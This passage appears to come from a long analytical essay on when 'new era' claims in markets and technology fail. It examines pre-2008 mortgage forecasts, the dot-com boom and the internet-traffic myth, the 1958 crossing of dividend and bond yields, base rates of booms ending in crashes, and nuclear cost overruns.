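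The bank gave the meltdown a probability of only 5 per cent, which made its estimate of the resulting losses almost useless. At that probability, the meltdown adds 0.05 × 17.1, or about 0.9 percentage points, to the expected loss. At 30 per cent it would have added 5.1 points, enough to change what the riskier securities were worth. Weighted by the bank's probabilities, the five scenarios imply that house prices would go on rising by about 5 per cent a year. Gerardi and colleagues found that the report did not discuss the meltdown's effects, although its tables implied downgrades even among highly rated securities.

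Another bank's 2006 estimates were just as good. Applied to a 20 per cent fall in prices, they would have put 35 per cent of borrowers behind on their payments by May 2008, and the actual figure was 39 per cent. Yet a third bank's analysts had written in December 2005 that a national fall in house prices appeared "remote", since prices had not fallen over any year since at least 1972. They knew about regional falls, but each had coincided with a deep regional recession, and few economists expected a national recession. Case (2008) lists major busts in Texas, the Northeast and California. Analysts at another bank objected that the national record looked so good only because it ignored inflation. In real terms, American house prices had fallen many times.

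Standard & Poor's made a different mistake. In September 2005 it tested a pool of loans, assuming that house prices fell 30 per cent for half of them and 10 per cent for the other half. It predicted losses of 5.8 per cent and no harm to any security with an investment-grade rating. Analysts at one of the banks replied that they estimated losses more than twice as high for the same scenario. Gerardi and colleagues conclude that the agency underestimated how strongly defaults respond to prices. The economist Deborah Lucas, a discussant of the paper, thought it more likely that the rating agencies understood single mortgages but misjudged the correlation between them.

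The risk of a supposedly safe mortgage security depends heavily on how correlated the losses on its loans are. In a simple example, a pool of loans is spread equally over ten regions. Each region has a 10 per cent chance of a slump in which its loans lose 30 per cent of their value, so one slump costs the pool 3 per cent. The holders of a senior security lose money only if the pool loses more than 12 per cent, which takes slumps in at least five regions. The chance of that is about 1 in 600 if the regions are independent, but 1 in 10 if they all slump together. The expected loss on the pool is 3 per cent in both cases, so an analyst who estimates it correctly can still badly misjudge the risk of the senior security.

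Belief in a recovery lasted well after house prices began to fall. In its monthly updates on house prices, one bank noted signs of stabilization in December 2006 and said in September 2007 that prices were near the bottom, but the headline of its November 2007 update began with "UGLY!"

### Did the insiders believe it?

Published research may not reflect what people privately thought. Lucas objected that analysts' reports are a sales tool, and that predicting a housing crash would have meant telling clients not to buy what the bank was selling. She noted that by 2004 the extra interest investors demanded on risky debt had fallen to less than half its historical average, even as the amount of such debt grew. She took this to mean that investors knew about the risk and accepted it. Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012) also puts incentives first, arguing that intermediaries exploited investors'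 poor information about private mortgage securities for short-term gain. If that is right, the safety claim was partly a sales pitch, and its failure is weaker evidence about honest forecasting.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people in the mortgage securities business expected a crash by looking at what they did with their own homes. They selected 400 mid-level managers who worked on mortgage securities from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and traced their property dealings through public records. They compared the managers with 400 analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders, and 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law. Someone who knew that a crash was coming should have sold early, or at least not bought more.

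In 2005 the mortgage managers bought 121 second or more expensive homes for every 1,000 homeowners among them, compared with 70 for the equity analysts and 82 for the lawyers. From 2004 to 2006 they also sold homes less often than the equity analysts did. Compared with keeping the homes they had owned in 2000, their trades through the end of 2010 cost them 2.7 percentage points more than the equity analysts' trades did. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance. Within the mortgage group, people who sold the securities did about 6 percentage points worse than people who bought them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sellers knew the securities were bad, at least if they expected the trouble to spread to housing as a whole.

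Bonuses could explain some of the buying, since the managers' incomes rose faster than the equity analysts'. But in 2007–09 many of the managers sold homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests that they had expected the good years to last. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether anyone had hedged by betting against housing shares. These managers were also not subprime borrowers, so someone could have distrusted subprime loans while feeling confident about a house in a good suburb. The study covers managers rather than chief executives, and bad incentives may have helped to produce the optimism. Still, it is hard to argue that most of these managers privately expected a national crash. Jan Hatzius, an economist at Goldman Sachs, had the same impression from talking to market analysts, most of whom refused to believe that American house prices could fall in cash terms.

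### Feedback and error

The decline in trading rules can be split roughly into luck and arbitrage. Mortgages don't allow a similar split, because the causes multiply each other. In the example of the two owners, it takes both a loan of 95 and a 10 per cent fall in price to leave an owner owing more than the house is worth. Souleles likewise noted that the statistical models provide no unique way to divide the blame between house prices and lending standards.

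Feedback probably accounts for most of the scale of the disaster. If lenders had kept asking for 20 per cent down, prices would probably have risen less, and most owners could have survived a moderate fall. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Gerardi and colleagues take no position on why prices rose so fast or fell so far, but they assume that no individual lender thought its own actions could affect prices. Lenders who think this way can drive a feedback loop without noticing it. Reinhart and Rogoff offer some support from other countries. In 18 of 26 banking crises that Reinhart studied with Graciela Kaminsky, the government had liberalised the financial sector within the previous five years, which usually leads to more lending.

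Lehman's analysts forecast badly even though the boom was already in the data by August 2005. They had to judge how likely prices were to fall after an exceptional rise, and like most of their colleagues they apparently relied on a few decades of rising prices in the United States alone. Reinhart and Rogoff found that American house prices had risen by more than prices did before five severe crises in other rich countries, including Japan's in 1992. In slides, Rogoff put the average fall in house prices after such crises at 36 per cent. Prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas fell by just over 30 per cent from the end of 2006 to 2011.

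In fairness to the analysts, long runs of foreign house prices were hard to get. Rogoff recalled that an official sent the pair a confidential set of data on his last day at work. And as Lucas said, a crash does not prove that 5 per cent was the wrong probability. But it was well known that Japan's prices had collapsed and that American prices had often fallen after adjusting for inflation. A probability of 15 or 20 per cent would have been easy to defend in 2005, and even that would have made the riskier securities look much worse.

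Feedback therefore did more damage here than it did to the trading rules, but it explains less of the forecasting failure. Most of that failure, perhaps two-thirds or more, looks like ordinary error by people who had done well out of the boom and relied on too short a record from too few places. That fraction is a judgement. It would be lower if the credit boom had grown mainly after the forecasts, and higher if prices would have fallen a long way even without loose lending.

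## Internet shares, 1995 to 2002

Unlike American houses in 2005, which were much the same as they had always been, the internet was new. People who bought internet shares in the late 1990s were relying on a claim about technology, that the internet would change the economy, and on a new-era claim, that the shares were worth their price however high it looked by older standards. The new-era claim mostly failed, even as the claim about technology was coming true.

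### The technology spread and the shares crashed

Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, sold shares to the public in August 1995. At the time there were about 23,000 web servers, the computers that deliver web pages. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, put the number at about 30 million by mid-2001 and 65 million by mid-2005.

The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, quadrupled between 1996 and its peak of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. It more than doubled in the final year of that rise. By October 2002 it had fallen by about three-quarters, to its 1996 level.

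The boom was narrow even within the Nasdaq. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) ranked Nasdaq shares by the ratio of their price to the company's sales. The top fifth, which included about nine in ten internet companies, quadrupled in roughly two years and then lost more than half of those gains by the end of 2000. Other Nasdaq shares had a much milder boom and crash. In slides on the same work, Brunnermeier and Nagel cite an estimate that earnings would have had to grow by about 3,000 per cent in ten years, or 41 per cent a year, to justify the price of internet shares, even if investors accepted no return in the meantime. The estimate generously assumed that the companies already had ordinary profit margins, although many were losing money.

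American productivity growth, measured as a three-year average, rose from about 1 per cent a year in 2002 to 2.5 per cent in 2004, just after shares hit bottom. The internet was surely not the only cause. An investor who correctly predicted the technology's success in 1999 could still have lost most of their money. Pástor and Veronesi note that in the long run new technology tends to benefit workers and consumers, not the companies that produce it.

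### A false figure for internet traffic

Some popular claims about the technology were also false. The best known was that internet traffic doubled every three months. In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, traced this figure to a real but brief spurt. Traffic on American backbones, the main long-distance links, rose from about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996, which is close to a doubling every three and a half months. Traffic roughly doubled every year before and after the spurt, but people kept quoting the faster rate. The table compares that rate with the estimates in Odlyzko's 2002 slides, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*.

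| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 24,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 384,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 6.1 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 98 million |

Simple arithmetic was enough to refute the claim. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold a year, or about 17 million-fold in the six years from the end of 1994. Odlyzko calculated that each of 500 million users would then have had to transfer about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most had modems limited to 28,000 bits a second and typically went online for less than an hour a day.

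The mistake was partly excusable, because official traffic statistics stopped in 1995 and, according to slides from CAIDA, an internet research group, network companies would not release their own. But by October 1998, well over a year before the Nasdaq peaked, *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) had given the correct growth rate of about 100 per cent a year.

A paper that the US Department of Commerce published in April 1998 cited UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies, for the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days (Odlyzko, 2010, mailing-list post). Odlyzko wrote in another post that two of UUNET's leaders had mostly been talking about capacity, and only on their own network. UUNET's chief operating officer dropped that distinction in September 2000, saying that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

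Telecoms companies built for the growth they expected. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, they laid enough long-distance fibre in the United States to multiply the total length by five, and better optical equipment multiplied what each fibre could carry by about 100. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. As well as believing the false rate, according to Odlyzko, people had applied it to the whole network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only 10 per cent of long-distance bandwidth. Telephone calls used 45 per cent and were growing by 10 per cent a year, and private data lines used the other 45 per cent and were growing by 40 per cent. If those rates continued for four years, demand would be

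0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ ≈ 4.0

times its starting level. That matches Odlyzko's later estimate of the actual increase, though he may have calculated it in much the same way.

The Wall Street analyst Jack Grubman argued that new capacity creates its own demand, which would have made the forecast self-fulfilling. He called shares in bandwidth companies "good values at any price since nobody can predict the true demand". Odlyzko's data from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, are evidence against this theory. SWITCH tripled the capacity of its congested link to the United States in December 1998 and raised it almost fivefold in 2000. Apart from a brief spurt after the first expansion, traffic kept growing at about 88 per cent a year. SWITCH is only one network, but its expansions are a fairly clean test of whether capacity creates demand.

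The traffic figure was wrong, and companies that believed it created a glut of bandwidth because they expected a shortage. Odlyzko thinks the myth "surely helped inflate" the prices of optical networking shares and may have contributed to the wider boom, but he doesn't measure its effect. He also disputes the idea of "internet time", that new products now spread much faster than before. He says that, apart from the web and its browsers, they still took about a decade to become widespread. So even forecasts about the technology itself had a mixed record.

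### How uncertainty can raise a price

Shares can also crash when nobody has made a mistake. A simple formula for the price of a share is

*P* = *D*/(*r* − *g*)

where *D* is next year's dividend, *r* is the annual return investors require and *g* is the rate at which dividends will grow for ever. If the dividend is $1, the required return is 10 per cent and growth is 7 per cent, the share is worth 1/0.03, or about $33.

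Now suppose growth has an even chance of being 5 per cent or 9 per cent. The average is still 7 per cent, but the share is worth $20 at 5 per cent growth and $100 at 9 per cent. Until the growth rate is known, the share is worth the average of those prices, $60. Uncertainty has almost doubled the price, because two extra points of growth add far more value than two fewer points take away. If growth proves to be 5 per cent, the price falls from $60 to $20, even though the buyers at $60 made a fair bet, with equal chances of gaining or losing $40. The fund manager Bill Miller defended his investment in Amazon in 1999 on similar grounds, arguing that he would lose little if he was wrong and gain a lot if he was right.

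Even the results of many companies may not show whether the price was fair. If each internet company's growth were independent of the others', the winners would make up for the losers and an index of their shares would stay near 60. But all of them depended on how much profit anyone could make online, which was very uncertain, and bad news about that would lower all their share prices together. A fair bet can lose without any feedback or error, but in a list of failed new eras it would look the same as a delusion.

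But this explanation can justify almost any price. If the range of growth rates is slightly wider, at 4.5 or 9.5 per cent, the two values are about $18 and $200, with an average of $109. That average depends heavily on the top growth rate, and dividends can't grow at even 9 per cent for ever without outgrowing the economy. In *Was There A Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), Pástor and Veronesi fitted a fuller model to the data and concluded that the uncertainty needed to explain Nasdaq prices at the peak was "high but plausible". They estimated how much uncertainty would make the prices fair, which doesn't show that investors were actually reasoning this way.

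### Can good news cause a crash?

Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 paper tries to explain why booms and crashes accompany successful technologies in particular. Their model works as follows:

1. A new technology appears, and nobody knows whether it will prove more or less productive than the old one. A few small firms use it while everyone else watches their results.
2. At this stage the risk is specific to those firms. If the technology fails, investors' total wealth hardly changes, so they don't require a higher return for bearing the risk. Uncertainty therefore raises the share price, as in the example above.
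3. Good results raise the profits that investors expect, and the shares rise.
4. Good results also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Everyone's wealth would then depend on it, and investors could no longer escape the risk by owning other shares. They begin to require a higher return, which lowers prices.
5. Early on, the effect of higher expected profits is stronger. Close to adoption, the effect of the higher required return is stronger, and the shares fall even though the news is still good.

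Suppose good news raises expected growth from 7 to 8 per cent but also raises the required return from 10 to 12 per cent. The price given by the formula then falls from $33 to $25.

Pástor and Veronesi simulated their model 50,000 times. Investors in the model do not expect a crash, and on average they earned the return they expected. The economy adopted the technology in only about 2 per cent of the runs, and the boom and crash appear when those runs are picked out afterwards. Historians make a similar selection when they study only the technologies that succeeded.

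Some of the evidence fits. A share's beta measures how strongly its price moves with the wider market, and so how much economy-wide risk it carries. The Nasdaq's beta, measured against shares on the older exchanges, rose from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002. Pástor and Veronesi found a similar rise for American railway shares in the 1850s, before prices fell around 1857.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and found that the crash comes from an artificial assumption. In the main version, the economy can adopt the technology only on one fixed date. On the model's standard settings, the new firms' shares are worth roughly five or six times as much if the technology just misses the standard for adoption as if it just meets it. Shortly before the date, a little good news can therefore make adoption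 the likely outcome and send prices down sharply.

If firms can instead adopt the technology whenever they like, good news only brings the expected adoption date a little closer. The return investors require rises gradually, and higher expected profits always outweigh that rise. Gutierrez and Ready found that share prices then rise steadily until adoption. They tried 16 combinations of settings without producing a crash, and got one only with other settings that they consider implausible.

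Pástor and Veronesi had also solved this more realistic version and reported very similar results. But they plotted the ratio of the firms' market value to their book value, which in the model is the capital the firms have built up. That ratio can fall while share prices rise. If it drops from 4 to 3 while book value doubles from 10 to 20, market value rises from 40 to 60.

The dot-com data also count against the 2009 explanation, which requires share prices to fall while profits are still improving. Gutierrez and Ready compared the prices of highly valued Nasdaq shares with the companies' profits relative to book value, and found that actual profits and analysts' forecasts fell along with prices. By contrast, AI companies' profits and share prices were both still rising at the end of 2025.

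Internet shares therefore seem to have crashed because of bad news about profits. The simpler explanation is still possible, since investors would have seen profits collapse if growth proved to be 5 per cent rather than 9. But they would also have seen profits collapse if the original hopes had been foolish. What well-informed investors did at the time is better evidence of whether prices were too high.

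### Traders who joined the boom

The economist Eugene Fama suggested in 1965 that if there are many sophisticated traders, they may burst bubbles "before they really get under way". *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why this might not happen. In its example, two identical contracts on German government bonds sell for 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London and sells in Frankfurt, knowing that the prices must eventually meet. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there demands 5,000 marks immediately. A trader who can't find the money has to give up at a loss, even though the prices would eventually have met.

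Most professional traders also manage other people's money. Their clients can't easily judge the trade, so when it loses money they can't tell bad luck from bad judgement, and it is reasonable for them to withdraw. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund that has invested all its money, *F*, will next have

*F* × (*ax* + 1 − *a*)

where *x* is 0.9 after a 10 per cent loss and *a* measures how strongly clients react to results. If *a* is 1, a fund of 100 shrinks to 90 because of the loss alone. If *a* is 3, it shrinks to 70, because clients withdraw another 20. The fund has the least money just when prices are furthest from their true value and the trade is most attractive. Traders who foresee this will also bet less at the start.

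Julian Robertson's Tiger Management refused to buy internet shares, and in the last quarter of 1999 one of the firm's main funds lost about 25 per cent of its assets to withdrawals. Robertson announced its liquidation in March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall. Even people investing their own money could be much too early. The economist Dean Baker reduced his exposure to the market about two years before the peak, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *These prophets of economic doom are worried about another collapse* (2026).

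Betting against internet shares was difficult, too. In *DotCom Mania* (2003), Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson argue that limits on short selling allowed optimists to outweigh pessimists in setting prices. According to NYU Stern's *Letter from the Dean*, the crash may have happened because company insiders sold large numbers of shares once their mandatory waiting periods ended. If so, high prices contributed to the crash by encouraging so many companies to sell shares.

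Many skilled traders bought internet shares, and these obstacles might explain only why a trader would stay away. Brunnermeier and Nagel studied the holdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000, using reports that large investors must file with the American regulator. In March 2000, the managers had 31 per cent of their share portfolios in the most highly priced Nasdaq shares, which made up only 21 per cent of the market. The reports leave out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also examined funds' monthly returns and found that short sales had not cancelled out this exposure.

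George Soros's firm bet on a crash too soon, in early 1999, but unlike Tiger it then bought into the boom. In the third quarter of that year it raised technology shares from less than 20 per cent of its portfolio to about 60 per cent. Its main fund attracted new money while Tiger was losing it. The fund lost money when prices fell, but it survived.

Many of the managers seem to have known that prices would fall. On average, they owned 0.54 per cent of a technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked, and 0.40 per cent at the end of the quarter in which it peaked. The technology shares they held beat similar shares by about 4.5 per cent over the following quarter, but their other shares did not. That result is hard to reconcile with prices being fair throughout, but it isn't conclusive, because the study covers only 12 quarters and the statistical significance is borderline.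 Some managers may also have been good at judging technology companies.

Traders may buy an overpriced share because nobody knows when others will sell. No single fund could have brought down the Nasdaq, whose shares were worth more than $5 trillion in 1999, so a trader who expected others to keep buying could profit by waiting. The managers in the study owned only about 0.3 per cent of American shares, so they can't have caused the boom by themselves. But Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) found that institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did until March 2000, and that hedge funds bought most aggressively. When the institutions sold, individuals bought even faster.

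This weakens the claim that traders quickly correct false new-era claims. Even the profits from published trading rules, which are easier to exploit, took years to shrink. Traders who shorted internet shares had no close substitute to hedge with, and joining the boom was often more profitable than betting against it. Informed traders probably helped sustain a bad claim for about two years.

Feedback therefore explains much of how high prices went and how suddenly they fell. It also explains part of the fall in profits, since the boom paid for too much fibre and too many competing companies. As a rough guess, feedback caused perhaps half of the share-price claim's failure, and the rest came from errors like the traffic figure or from reasonable bets that lost. Nobody has separated these causes in the data. Anyone who finds Pástor and Veronesi's "high but plausible" uncertainty convincing would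 attribute well under half of the failure to feedback.

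## Dividend yields after 1958, a new era that lasted

The new era that investors paid for in internet shares was over by 2002, but an earlier one, in American dividend yields, lasted about half a century. A share's dividend yield is a year's dividends divided by its price. Until 1958, American shares had almost always yielded more than government bonds. After that they yielded less, and people who expected the old relation to return had to wait until 2008.

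### The yields cross

Safehaven, a financial website, calculated from Robert Shiller's monthly data that shares yielded an average of 1.78 percentage points more than 10-year Treasury bonds between 1871 and 1957. From 1900 to 1957, according to the blog The Irrelevant Investor, shares had the higher yield 99.1 per cent of the time. Investors thought this was natural because shares were riskier and had to pay more to attract buyers.

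They also treated a narrow gap as a signal to sell shares. The dividend yield had dipped below the bond yield in 1929, the year of the crash. When it did so again in the summer of 1958, *Business Week* published an article called "An Evil Omen Returns", according to The Irish Times' *No return yet to price stability*. The magazine noted that investors had done well to cut their shareholdings whenever the two yields converged.

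Peter Bernstein was then a young investment adviser, and his two older partners assured him that the crossing was an anomaly that markets would soon correct. His *Two Little-Noted Features Of The Markets And The Economy* (2008) gives the quarterly yields for 1958. The table also includes Safehaven's earlier average and two later figures that FinanceProfessorBlog's *For first time in 50 years, stocks yielding more than bonds* (2008) took from MarketWatch.

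| Period | Dividend yield | 10-year Treasury yield | Gap in favour of shares (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871–1957, average | | | +1.78 |
| Second quarter of 1958 | 3.9% | 2.9% | +1.0 |
| Third quarter of 1958 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0 |
| Fourth quarter of 1958 | 3.3% | 3.8% | −0.5 |
| 1958–2008, average | | | −3.7 |
| Early December 2008 | 3.3% | 2.7% | +0.6 |

### Why bonds came to yield more

Rearranging the share-price formula *P* = *D*/(*r* − *g*) gives a dividend yield of *r* − *g*, the return investors require minus the growth they expect. In *Inflation and the stock market*, Geert Bekaert and Eric Engstrom break the yields on shares and bonds into parts. Leaving out a premium for uncertainty about inflation, the parts are:

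dividend yield = real interest rate + equity premium − real dividend growth

bond yield = real interest rate + expected inflation

The equity premium is the extra return investors want for the risk of holding shares. Expected inflation adds to the bond yield but not the dividend yield, because a bond pays fixed sums, whereas companies can usually raise their dividends as prices rise. Suppose the real interest rate is 2 per cent, the equity premium 4, real dividend growth 1 and expected inflation zero. Shares then yield 5 per cent and bonds 2. If the premium falls to 3 while growth and expected inflation both rise to 2, shares yield 3 per cent and bonds 4. Modest changes in three beliefs are enough to make bonds yield more than shares, and people have offered all three as causes.

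Inflation was probably the main reason dividend yields fell below bond yields and stayed there. In the second quarter of 1958, American output was shrinking at an annual rate of 10.4 per cent, yet consumer prices were rising at 3.2 per cent. Prices had fallen in earlier recessions, so bondholders had reason to think that inflation was now permanent. Bernstein's figures imply that inflation averaged about 4 per cent a year over the next fifty years. The average gap between dividend and bond yields shifted by about 5.5 percentage points after 1958. If investors had expected little inflation before then and about 4 per cent a year afterwards, that change would account for most of the shift.

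Expected growth also rose. The economy recovered strongly from the 1958 recession, and investors stopped expecting another Great Depression. Buying shares in fast-growing companies for their future dividends was becoming respectable.

The third cause is a change in what people thought was risky. The fund manager M&G (2016) quotes a 1997 essay in which Bernstein wrote that conservative investors before 1950 had 150 years of history to support their view that bonds were safer. But between 1950 and 1981, long-term Treasuries lost 2 per cent a year after inflation, cutting investors' purchasing power nearly in half. Most of those losses came after 1958, so they better explain why the new relation lasted than why it began. In *Stocks vs. Bonds* (2000), Clifford Asness tested the related idea that the gap depends on how volatile shares and bonds have been in the long run. His model fits the data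 from 1871 to 1998 very well, though slow-moving series like these can match closely by chance.

People began to talk about growth and an end to depressions only after dividend yields had fallen below bond yields, and Bernstein wondered whether to call these ideas explanations or rationalizations. Few people seem to have forecast the change, so it is stronger evidence that a new era can last than that anyone can recognise one in advance.

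### Why trading did not reverse the change

Bernstein's partners were in effect predicting that share prices would fall or bond prices would rise. With bonds yielding 3.8 per cent and dividends unchanged, share prices would have had to fall by 13 per cent for the two yields to meet, and by 41 per cent to restore the old average gap.

A trader who agreed with them could have sold $100 of shares short and bought Treasuries with the money. In the first year the bonds would have paid $3.80 and the trader would have owed the lender of the shares $3.30 in dividends, leaving 50 cents. But dividends grew about 6 per cent a year from 1947 to 2008, to forty times their starting level. At that rate the dividends owed would have exceeded the interest by the fourth year, and the trader would also have been losing money as share prices rose. Nothing guaranteed that the two yields would meet again, so there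 was no date by which the trade had to pay off.

Investors who acted on their belief in the new era created it rather than undermining it. Those who expected dividends to grow bought shares, which raised share prices and lowered the dividend yield. Those who feared inflation sold bonds, which raised the bond yield. These trades pushed the dividend yield below the bond yield, and once prices had adjusted, there was no easy profit left for arbitrage to remove.

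Market feedback therefore undermines some financial claims much more than others. A published trading rule earns less as more people use it, but the claim of 1958 was only that shares deserved a higher price relative to bonds than before. That claim can stay true however many people believe it, as long as dividends grow and inflation continues.

But the new relation wasn't permanent. In November 2008, as share prices collapsed, Bernstein wrote that he would not be surprised if the yields crossed back, but would not expect the reversal to last. Safehaven's *Stocks vs. Bonds* dates the start of the reversal to 18 November and reports that it lasted less than five months. The yields crossed back again in 2012, and by July 2016 shares yielded about a percentage point more than Treasuries, this time mainly because bond yields had fallen.

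Other patterns in the same data broke down. From 1970 to 1999, dividend yields and bond yields rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.77, and many observers took this to be a lasting law. But the correlation had been −0.59 from 1954 to 1969, and was −0.78 from 2000 to 2008.

### How often booms end in crashes

One lasting new era is weak evidence of how often such claims turn out to be true. Nobody has a complete list of new-era claims, but researchers have counted large rises in share prices, which usually come with a story about why the old limits no longer apply.

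In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) used yearly data from about 40 national stock markets between 1900 and 2014, mostly measured in dollars. He included markets that closed because of war or revolution and counted them as almost total losses, since a sample of only the survivors would have made booms look safer. He found 72 cases in which a market had at least doubled in a single year. In the following year, three of those markets halved and six doubled again. Five years after the boom year, 11 were below half their level at the end of that year, and 19 had at least doubled.

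Crashes were more common after industry booms. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) identified 40 run-ups between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares gained at least 100 per cent in two years and also beat the market by that much. In 21 of the 40, the shares then crashed, meaning they fell by at least 40 per cent at some point in the next two years. The table compares the two studies, with the crash rate for all periods in the last column.

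| Boom | Cases | Definition of a crash | Crashed | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National market doubles in one year | 72 | Down by half after five years | 15% | 6% |
| National market doubles in three years | 451 | Down by half after five years | 10% | 6% |
| American industry gains 100% in two years | 40 | Down 40% at any point within two years | 53% | 14% |
| Foreign industry gains 100% in two years | 107 | Down 40% at any point within two years | 50% | 24% |
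| American industry gains 150% in two years | 15 | Down 40% at any point within two years | 80% | 14% |

Part of the difference comes from the definitions. Goetzmann's five-year figure leaves out markets that crashed and then partly recovered. Finland's fell by 56 per cent in the three years after 1999 but was back above half its starting level by 2004. In his yearly values, 18 of the 72 markets were below half their starting level at the end of at least one of the five years, and counting them all raises the rate from 15 to 25 per cent. Greenwood and colleagues' definition, on the other hand, includes falls in which early buyers lost no money. Precious metals shares count as a crash after December 1979 because they fell by 48 per cent from a later peak, but someone who bought in that month was 9 per cent ahead two years later. The rates also differ because single industries are more volatile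 than whole national markets.

The 40 industry booms are far from independent. Four of the 21 crashes belong to the boom of the late 1920s and another four to the dot-com boom, so the 53 per cent figure is less certain than it looks.

Although 21 of the 40 industries crashed, the group roughly broke even over two years, as did the market over the same periods. Those 21 had lost 42 per cent by then, and the other 19 had gained 46 per cent. Even in the industries that crashed, prices rose by another 30 per cent on average before they peaked.

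Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated the industry test with data up to 2024 and with a separate set of industries from 1871 to 1938. In both datasets, average returns after a boom were close to the market's. They think industries that boom tend to be volatile, which makes both crashes and further large gains more likely. But in Greenwood and colleagues' data, the chance of another boom did not rise after a run-up, and crashes remained unusually common even after allowing for past volatility.

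Goetzmann and colleagues found only 65 months since 1792 in which the American market had doubled over the previous three years. Within five years, the market had lost the whole gain after 10 of those months and doubled again after 7. Many of the three-year periods overlap, so they may represent only a few separate booms, and the researchers warn against calculating odds from them.

### What a history of crises leaves out

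Greenwood and colleagues remark that historical accounts of bubbles usually rest on the ones that burst. Suppose somebody made a new-era claim during each of the 40 American booms in their data. A historian of crashes would write about the 21 that crashed, find the claim in every one, and might reasonably conclude that people always make it before a crash. A reader could easily infer that a crash always follows the claim, although one followed only 53 per cent of the time. The historian would have written the same book even if there had been another 60 booms that held, which would have lowered the rate to 21 per cent.

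In symbols, the sceptic needs the first of these probabilities, and the historian supplies the second:

P(failure | claim) = P(claim | failure) × P(failure) / P(claim)

To estimate how often new-era claims fail, we have to know how often people make them, including in times when nothing goes wrong. The change of 1958 caused no crisis, so it isn't in Reinhart and Rogoff's record. Such records also leave out claims that failed without causing a crisis, so they can make the failure rate look either too high or too low.

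A new-era claim can also hold for so long that calling it a failure means little. Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese bank, doubled in price in 1602, and their yield fell from 3 per cent to 1.5. Goetzmann notes that the price eventually returned to its old level, in 1683. Investors who sold in 1603 would have missed a 20-year boom and waited 80 years for the fall they expected.

Templeton did not think new-era claims always fail. He estimated that people who say things will be different are right one time in five, according to a *New York Times* article of 11 October 1987 that Marks (1996) recalls in *Will It Be Different This Time?* Eight days after the article appeared, the American market had fallen by about 30 per cent. Templeton's figure was an investor's impression, not a count, and it matches the counts only for the most extreme industry booms. For an industry whose shares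 have only doubled in two years, a failure rate of about one half is easier to defend, though that rate describes share prices, not claims about the industry itself.

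## Nuclear and solar power

Trading did not undo the new relation between dividend and bond yields, but that relation still depended on market prices. Forecasts of what a power station will cost are less exposed to trading, since no trader can make one false by betting on it. Nuclear and solar power are useful for testing such forecasts because both produce electricity and they came into use at nearly the same time. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells found their first practical use in 1958, on the satellite Vanguard I. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the price of solar capacity at about $1,910 a watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Over much the same period, the cost of American nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled.

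### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a gathering of science writers that their children would probably have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted an end to regional famines, fast and safe travel under the sea, and much longer lives. Critics have quoted the phrase ever since as the nuclear industry's broken promise, and defenders have answered that Strauss meant fusion, which his agency was then researching in secret. *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, concludes that he meant fission. When radio interviewers asked Strauss about atomic power stations a few days after the speech, he said the day might be "close at hand".

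But Strauss told his audience he was speaking for himself, and the electricity companies disowned the remark. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth, because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. That objection should have been enough to discredit the remark at the time, since somebody has to pay for the plant and the wires even if the fuel is free.

Strauss's remark is therefore a poor example of a failed expert forecast. The cost estimates that people used to decide whether to build plants are better examples. According to Farmer and Lafond, American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of American plants begun after 1970 in which the average overrun was 241 per cent, which means that a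 plant with a budget of $1 billion would end up costing $3.4 billion.

### The cost of reactors

Nuclear power became more expensive even in France, where conditions seemed most favourable. From the early 1970s the country built 58 reactors of one basic type, and a single state-owned utility, EDF, ordered standard designs in bulk under stable rules. The reactors came to supply nearly 80 per cent of France's electricity. In *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, Grubler (2009) considers this the most successful expansion of its kind in any industrialised country, but finds that costs more than tripled.

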